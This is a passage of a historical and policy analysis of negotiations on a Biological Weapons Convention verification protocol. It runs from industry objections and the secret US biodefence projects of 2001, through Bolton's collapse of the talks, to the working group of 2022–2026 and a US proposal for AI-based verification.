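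Rosenberg argued that the draft was less intrusive than the CWC, which already covered many of the same sites because companies make most drugs chemically and sites that handle toxins fall under both treaties. The Food and Drug Administration and importing countries also regularly inspected American drug plants. This is a strong reply to the claim that any foreign visitor would be an intolerable risk, but a weaker reply to concerns about reputation, because a routine check on drug quality does not associate a company with germ warfare.

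### Where industry and arms controllers agreed

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper of August 2000, found more common ground between drug makers and supporters of the protocol than the speech in Geneva suggested. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues wrote it as members of committees from the Federation of American Scientists and PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies. The group included Rosenberg and employees of Merck and Glaxo Wellcome.

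Both organisations supported yearly declarations and investigations, and both wanted managed access to apply to all on-site activity. Under the proposal, American law would let a private plant's managers, not the government, decide what to show, because the managers knew which information was confidential. Owners would help prepare any declaration about their facilities and would have to approve it. Companies could comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone taking part in a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement based on normal commercial terms.

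The Federation and industry could not agree on visits made without an accusation. The Federation thought transparency and clarification visits were essential to an effective protocol, while industry thought their value did not justify the risk to trade secrets and reputations. Majak told Congress the following month that PhRMA would accept such visits only if they were voluntary and educational. PhRMA declined an invitation to explain its position at the hearing.

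Rosenberg later wrote that American companies would surely cooperate if their government asked them to, as European ones had. She accused US officials of encouraging industry's objections and using them as "a shield for unstated government policy concerns". The joint paper partly supports her, since it shows that companies were willing to work out practical safeguards. But Klotz and colleagues also recorded a firm objection to the visits central to the draft. Their paper appeared seven months before Tóth's text, and Rosenberg acknowledged that the industry associations were avoiding a public position on that text.

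### Trial visits and mock inspections

Other governments had held trial visits to try to settle the question. Rosenberg counted 12 reported to the Ad Hoc Group, most of them by American allies. Half involved more than one country or had foreign observers. Every report concluded that such visits would increase confidence in compliance and that the host could protect confidential information. The visits are the most direct tests of Mahley's claim about biological sites, although most of the governments that ran them wanted a protocol and the visitors had no commercial reason to look for secrets.

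The United States submitted no official report of its own. The Pentagon had made a trial visit to a vaccine facility in October 1995, but Koch said only that it had underscored the "unique challenges" of the technology. In 1999 Congress ordered further trials. The Commerce Department nearly secured a private site for one, but the plant got new owners, who were less willing. By July 2001 no American drug company had hosted an official trial. Mahley explained that sharing the results would have meant giving one firm's information to its competitors.

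Alan Zelicoff, a physician and physicist at Sandia National Laboratories who had advised the US delegation, said that the United States had held mock inspections and that they had gone badly. In June 2001 he told the House subcommittee that a few junior staff at the National Security Council had tried to suppress the results. The following March he told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, in a hearing published as *Reducing the Threat of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2002), that the tests had shown most of the proposed measures to be "worse than worthless". He said the data were so ambiguous that they confused inspectors and undermined confidence in compliance.

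Mahley partly confirmed this. Asked about the charge of suppression, he said that Zelicoff believed what he was saying and that activities at US government facilities had raised some ambiguities. He did not say whether anyone had hidden the results. Neither man told Congress how many inspections there had been, where they had taken place or what the mock inspectors had got wrong, so outsiders could not compare them with the 12 foreign trials. Zelicoff complained to the Senate that inspections produced misleading information, but he did not say that the tests had exposed any secrets.

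### The secret projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), which revealed three of the government's secret biodefence projects.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997, and under it built and tested a partial model of a Soviet germ bomb. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs. The Pentagon assembled a small germ production plant in the Nevada desert, a project later known as Bacchus, to find out how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes for dangerous germs. In the third project, still only a plan, the Pentagon would recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported making, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. Russia had promised a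 sample but never sent one. The work was to be part of Project Jefferson, a wider Pentagon effort to track biological threats.

| | Clear Vision | Nevada plant (Bacchus) | Anthrax strain (Jefferson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | CIA | Pentagon | Defense Intelligence Agency, which took over a CIA plan in 2001 |
| Legal review | CIA lawyers, then several departments led by a White House lawyer | None mentioned in the article | Pentagon lawyers |
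| White House role | Learned of it after it had started, then let it continue | Not told, according to former officials | National Security Council due to give final approval in September 2001 |
| State in September 2001 | Ended in Clinton's last year | Completed under Clinton | Not yet begun |

Former officials said nobody had briefed President Clinton on these programmes, although he took an intense interest in germ weapons. The White House did not know their full extent, and no single office checked such proposals against the country's treaty commitments.

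Inside the government, the legal dispute was mainly over whether the model bomb was lawful. The BWC's exception for protective and other peaceful purposes applies to germs and toxins, while a separate clause bans weapons and equipment meant to deliver them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The CIA's lawyers held that the model was lawful because its purpose was defensive, and the review led by the White House reached the same conclusion. After the tests ended in 2000, officials reopened the question but could not reach a consensus. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it, and another official agreed.

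The CIA's reading relies on the word "hostile", since an agency that builds a model to study a threat does not mean to attack anyone with it. But any government could say the same, and the Soviet Union and Iraq had both described their weapons programmes as defensive. Some American officials admitted to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out the same three projects.

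### Secrecy as a reason for the rejection

Unnamed administration officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. In July, Mahley had referred in his speech only to provisions that would harm "legitimate national security efforts", and the example he gave Congress was about gaps in American defences, not about experiments that other governments might consider illegal.

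Under the draft protocol, the laboratory chosen to make the anthrax strain, run by the contractor Battelle in West Jefferson, Ohio, would probably have been open to visits. Each state would also have had to declare ten years of past defensive work, which would have included the two finished projects, although a government might have described them only in outline. An official who wanted to keep all three projects secret therefore had a good reason to oppose the draft.

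But this claim comes from anonymous officials in one article, and they called secrecy a significant reason, not the only one. The United States had been trying to limit biodefence declarations for years, and many security officials in both administrations opposed the draft because they thought it would reveal weaknesses. Lacey's argument about undeclared sites would have been just as strong without the projects. The article makes it likely that secrecy influenced the decision but does not show how much.

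### Defending the work and hiding it

A senior Bush administration official told the newspaper that all the projects were "fully consistent" with the BWC and necessary to protect Americans. CIA spokesman Bill Harlow said the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees on its own work. Harlow did not speak for the Pentagon, so his statement is compatible with the complaint that the White House lacked a full picture.

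When reporters described the secret research to Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the BWC, he called it "foolish, but not illegal". He thought experiments on germs or munitions could be justified, but that governments should do them openly, where scientists and the public could examine them. He said that when a secret programme leaks, other countries ignore lawyers' fine distinctions and assume the worst. He also doubted that other countries would be open if the United States was not.

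Mahley feared that declarations would invite suspicion of innocent work, while Leonard thought that hiding innocent work made it look guilty. A government could address most of Leonard's concern by declaring that it is testing a vaccine against a new strain, without publishing the results. This would not fully address Mahley's concern, since an enemy would learn something even from the name of the strain.

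The United States could already have made such a declaration in the voluntary annual reports that BWC members exchanged. Miller and colleagues did not discuss these reports, but they described the projects as previously undisclosed. This suggests the American reports had either left out the projects or described them too vaguely for anyone to recognise.

In December 2001, after anthrax sent through the post had killed five people in the United States, the *Baltimore Sun* reported that Army scientists at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been making small amounts of anthrax powder. The Army confirmed this and said the work was for testing defences. The BWC permits small quantities for that purpose, but other countries had again learned of the work from a newspaper.

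Foreign governments said little in public about the September article. The attacks of 11 September came a week later and soon pushed the article out of the news.

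## Bolton's attempt to end the negotiations and what followed

The BWC's Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001, less than four months after Mahley's speech there. In between, al-Qaeda had attacked New York and Washington, and someone had posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. The attacks made biological weapons much more urgent for the US government but did not make it reconsider the protocol. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, led the American delegation. In its opening speech, *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference* (Bolton 2001), he told delegates that "the arms control approaches of the past" would not solve current problems. At a press briefing the same day, he called the draft protocol dead and said it was "not going to be resurrected".

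### Naming the violators

Bolton announced that he would "name names", which he said some people would have avoided before 11 September.

| State | Status under the BWC in 2001 | Bolton's accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Member | Its weapons programme was "beyond dispute" and had probably improved since UN inspections stopped in 1998 |
| North Korea | Member | It had produced germ agents and might have put them into weapons |
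| Iran | Member | It had probably produced agents and put them into weapons |
| Libya | Member | It had a programme at the research stage and might be able to make small quantities |
| Syria | Signed but not ratified | The same as Libya |
| Sudan | Not a member | It had a growing interest in starting a programme |

Bolton said that Washington would speak privately to other states it suspected. A reporter asked whether he had not named them because they were friendly, and he answered only that American diplomacy had to take many factors into account. Russia was not on his list, despite the doubts Leonard had raised about the old Soviet programme.

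Reporters also asked whether the United States would take its accusations through the BWC's own procedures. Bolton would not commit to this, saying he did not "feel the need to clarify them" because American information was good enough to support them. Other members therefore had to take the accusations on trust. The one he made most confidently, against Iraq, did not hold up well. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that Iraq had worked on biological weapons for military use after 1996, when UN inspectors had its main production plant destroyed.

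Bolton cited Iraq as evidence that inspections fail. He argued that if UNSCOM, with its extraordinary powers, could not fully dismantle a determined government's programme, the much weaker protocol had no chance. The Survey Group's findings suggest that UNSCOM had achieved more than he thought. But it had done so with access that no member would have granted under the protocol, so his doubts about the draft do not depend entirely on his being right about Iraq.

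At the briefing Bolton said the draft had three fatal defects: it put biodefence, commercial secrets and export controls at risk. He went further than Mahley on exports, saying the draft would have "hopelessly compromised" Western controls. Bolton did not explain what had changed since July, when Mahley had been willing to support most of the article on transfers.

### What Washington offered instead

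Most of Bolton's alternative measures were for governments to carry out at home. Each member would make what the BWC forbids a crime and improve its extradition agreements for such offences. It would also control who could handle dangerous microbes, and it would report any release that might affect other countries. Scientists working with these microbes would have a code of conduct, and governments would consider overseeing high-risk experiments.

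The package also included international measures. Members would accept inspectors whenever the UN Secretary-General decided that a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack needed investigating. They could settle other doubts about compliance by mutual consent, for example through voluntary visits. They would give more support to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance and say in advance what help they could offer in an emergency.

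Bolton wanted the conference to endorse all this in its final declaration. The declaration would bind members only politically, but it required neither an amendment to the BWC nor more years of negotiation. National laws can also apply to terrorists and rogue scientists, whom the protocol did little to address. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, so tighter control over access to pathogens addressed a real danger.

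The package was much weaker against the governments Bolton had just accused. A state with a secret weapons programme would not prosecute its own staff for working on it, and it could refuse a voluntary visit. Only the Secretary-General's inspections would have required members to let anyone in. When a reporter suggested that the permanent members of the Security Council could veto these, Bolton replied that the veto was "a fact of life".

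He also told delegates that the draft protocol had contemplated none of his measures except emergency assistance. This was wrong, because Tóth's text provided for investigations of suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, and a procedure to clarify doubts about compliance. Asked about the overlap at the briefing, Bolton said more cautiously that the protocol had addressed "very few" of his proposals.

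### The last day of the conference

By Thursday 6 December delegates had a first draft of the final declaration and worked through it until midnight. Rissanen reported in *Anger After The Ambush* that two large questions were still open: how to refer to states that broke the treaty, and what should follow the conference. Several smaller disputes remained, including how to mention the anthrax letters and whether to create a committee on trade and cooperation, as the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries wanted.

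The drafting committee slowed down on Friday morning. Some delegates complained that the Americans were reopening points that others had thought settled and would not explain why. However, the United States softened its position on violations. It had wanted the declaration to call on guilty states to "terminate their offensive biological weapons programmes". It now proposed that members express "grave concern" that compliance had been "subject to doubt in certain cases". Key delegations discussed this wording informally during the day, and Rissanen heard that they were making encouraging progress.

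The Western countries also met that day, but the American delegation told them nothing about what it was about to do, according to Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*.

Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the United States proposed that members meet annually from November 2002 to assess how governments were carrying out the measures agreed at the conference and to consider new ones. Members could set up expert groups, but these groups could not "negotiate measures". In exchange, the conference would end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate.

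The committee broke off so that delegations could consult in their regional groups. European Union members were so angry that they boycotted the Western meeting and held their own. At the Western meeting, close allies confronted the Americans about the lack of warning. After a short meeting of the conference's General Committee, delegates agreed to adjourn until 11 November 2002, adopted an interim procedural report and left early that evening.

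The proposal prevented agreement on a final declaration, which needed consensus, meaning that no state objected. Only the United States wanted to end the mandate. Nearly every other state would have objected to a declaration that ended it, but leaving the mandate in place would have denied the United States what it had asked for in return for annual meetings. There was no time to find compromise wording.

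The Ad Hoc Group was already idle. At its last session, after the United States rejected the protocol, it had been unable to agree even on a procedural report, and one observer at the conference called it "a Sleeping Beauty". But its mandate was the only one members had ever agreed on for negotiating a binding instrument. They could not have replaced it without American consent, and the United States likewise needed their consent to abolish the group.

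### Two accounts of the breakdown

Bolton and an unnamed State Department official gave one explanation of these events, and officials in Geneva and Europe gave another. Brugger recorded both.

| Question | American officials | Officials in Geneva and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Did others have warning? | "We had foreshadowed for weeks that this was coming" | It came "out of the blue", and no other delegation knew |
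| Why on the last day? | "That's when you negotiate" | Holding it back was "treacherous" and "sabotage" |
| What blocked the declaration? | The dispute over non-compliance | The American proposal, which "killed any chance at agreement" |
| Who was to blame? | Some EU and non-aligned states, which used the proposal as an excuse to end a failing conference | The United States |

Bolton's claim about warning has some basis. On 19 November he had told reporters that the United States wanted "to get away from both the protocol and the Ad Hoc group", and anyone who read the transcript could see that Washington no longer wanted the group. But he did not say that he would ask the conference to abolish it, and in his speech that day he had urged delegates to avoid "procedural or tactical divisiveness". The silence at the Western meeting on 7 December, the obvious place to tell allies, is harder to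 reconcile with his account, and their surprise was probably genuine.

The State Department official had a stronger argument on non-compliance. Iran was leading resistance to the American wording, and delegates had called the issue "make or break" throughout the conference. Some non-aligned states were also demanding a way to overturn refusals to export biotechnology, which Western governments would not accept. The conference might well have failed even without Bolton's intervention. Still, the talks on non-compliance were making progress on the last day, partly because of an American concession, and the proposal made them irrelevant.

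It also put much of Bolton's own package at risk. Delegates had largely agreed to call for national criminal laws, a code of conduct for scientists, support for disease surveillance, and an international team to help with outbreaks, all of which had been in his speech. Without a declaration, none of them took effect.

Many delegates thought Bolton had wanted to wreck the conference. The State Department official called the conference a "success" because it had drawn attention to violations. That comment suggests that the US government could accept the outcome, but it is not evidence that anyone planned it.

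### Annual meetings and an unused mandate

Before the conference resumed, American diplomats told allies that they wanted no more meetings until the next Review Conference in 2006. Tóth, who was now presiding over the Review Conference itself, drew up a compromise and offered it without room for amendment. In November 2002 the members accepted it. They would meet for a week each year from 2003 to 2005, after preparatory meetings of experts, to discuss five subjects:

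- national laws against biological weapons
- the security of dangerous microbes
- responses to alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks
- disease surveillance
- codes of conduct for scientists

All five subjects had appeared in some form in Bolton's speech. Delegates could discuss them at the meetings but not negotiate binding measures, which was close to what the United States had proposed on 7 December. Washington did not get the mandate terminated, and the Fifth Review Conference never adopted a final declaration.

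The Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, but its mandate remains formally in force. When members created a new working group in 2022, they stated that it did not "supersede, supplant or change" the 1994 mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The clause lets states that still want the old negotiations keep their legal claim to them, but it has little practical effect because any government could still block the Ad Hoc Group.

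Annual meetings became the norm. In 2006 members added a three-person secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. It helps with paperwork and meetings but cannot carry out inspections.

Later American governments changed their tone more than their policy. In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, Bolton's successor under Barack Obama, told BWC members that the administration would not revive the protocol negotiations because a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification. The Bush administration had reached the same conclusion, but Tauscher put more emphasis on cooperation and openness. The Biden administration went further in November 2021, when it proposed a new group of experts to examine ways of increasing transparency and confidence in compliance, but it did not endorse a return to the 2001 text.

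### The working group since 2022

The Ninth Review Conference created the working group in December 2022. The group's mandate covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and allows it to consider "possible legally-binding measures". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said that the conference's main achievement was to break "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. The group did not finish by then and must now report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

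Under the chair's draft of October 2025, the group would recommend that a second working group, open to every member, develop a verification system. The second group would study declarations, on-site and off-site methods, investigations and a possible permanent organisation, most of which the Ad Hoc Group had covered by 2001. The second group's methods would have to produce "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance" without harming national security or intellectual property. Mahley could have accepted those conditions, though he thought no inspection system could meet them.

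The second group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian chair, has suggested that members might put some of the current group's other decisions into effect in 2027.

Richard Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by February 2026 there was a clear consensus in favour of the second group, but that members disagreed about what it should verify. The United States wanted to limit verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they have. Some delegations also wanted it to cover peaceful cooperation under Article X. Others pointed out that the treaty contains further prohibitions. Some also insisted that verification had to be legally binding to work, and in August the United States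 raised questions about the phrase "legally binding".

On 21 August the Dutch facilitator proposed a compromise that followed the structure of Article I. The second group would discuss banned activities first, then germs and toxins and their quantities, and finally equipment and means of delivery. Nobody objected, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting.

Delegations had now provisionally agreed on almost all the points about what the verification talks might cover. According to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), the secretariat said that 93.5 per cent of the text of the whole report had been agreed formally or informally. Any state may withdraw its agreement to the parts if members do not adopt the whole, so the figure makes the work look more secure than it is. Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that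 had objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions.

Export controls are among the hardest subjects, as they were in 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the same division between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that want to keep control over what they sell. In August delegates argued over whether a sentence on national export rules should mention Article X. The United States objected that the sentence would be unbalanced unless it also mentioned Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. France, Germany and Japan also opposed naming Article X, while Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted it included.

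Bencini warned in August that if the group failed, its work might have been wasted and members would be back where they were in 2021. The group's tenth and last planned session opened on 7 December 2026, leaving it five days to finish. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the BWC still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

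### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the announcement unexpected. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025), published on the arms control blog The Trench, noted that the announcement seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification mechanisms.

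The follow-up in Geneva has been modest. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, who now holds Bolton's old responsibility for arms control, gave the keynote at an American side event on AI and the treaty. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed discussion questions, beginning with "What exactly is AI?" The United States held another side event, this time with Germany, on 19 August 2026. According to UNODA's programme, speakers would discuss current practical uses of AI in carrying out the treaty, and longer-term possibilities "once AI models are more mature" and more data was available. Neither the flyer nor the programme described a verification system.

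Side events are not part of the negotiations. Guthrie's reports on the August session record American interventions on binding measures, funding and the choice of experts. They record no proposal for an AI system, though much of the bargaining took place in private. Better models alone would not supply the missing data, which the BWC still does not require members to provide.
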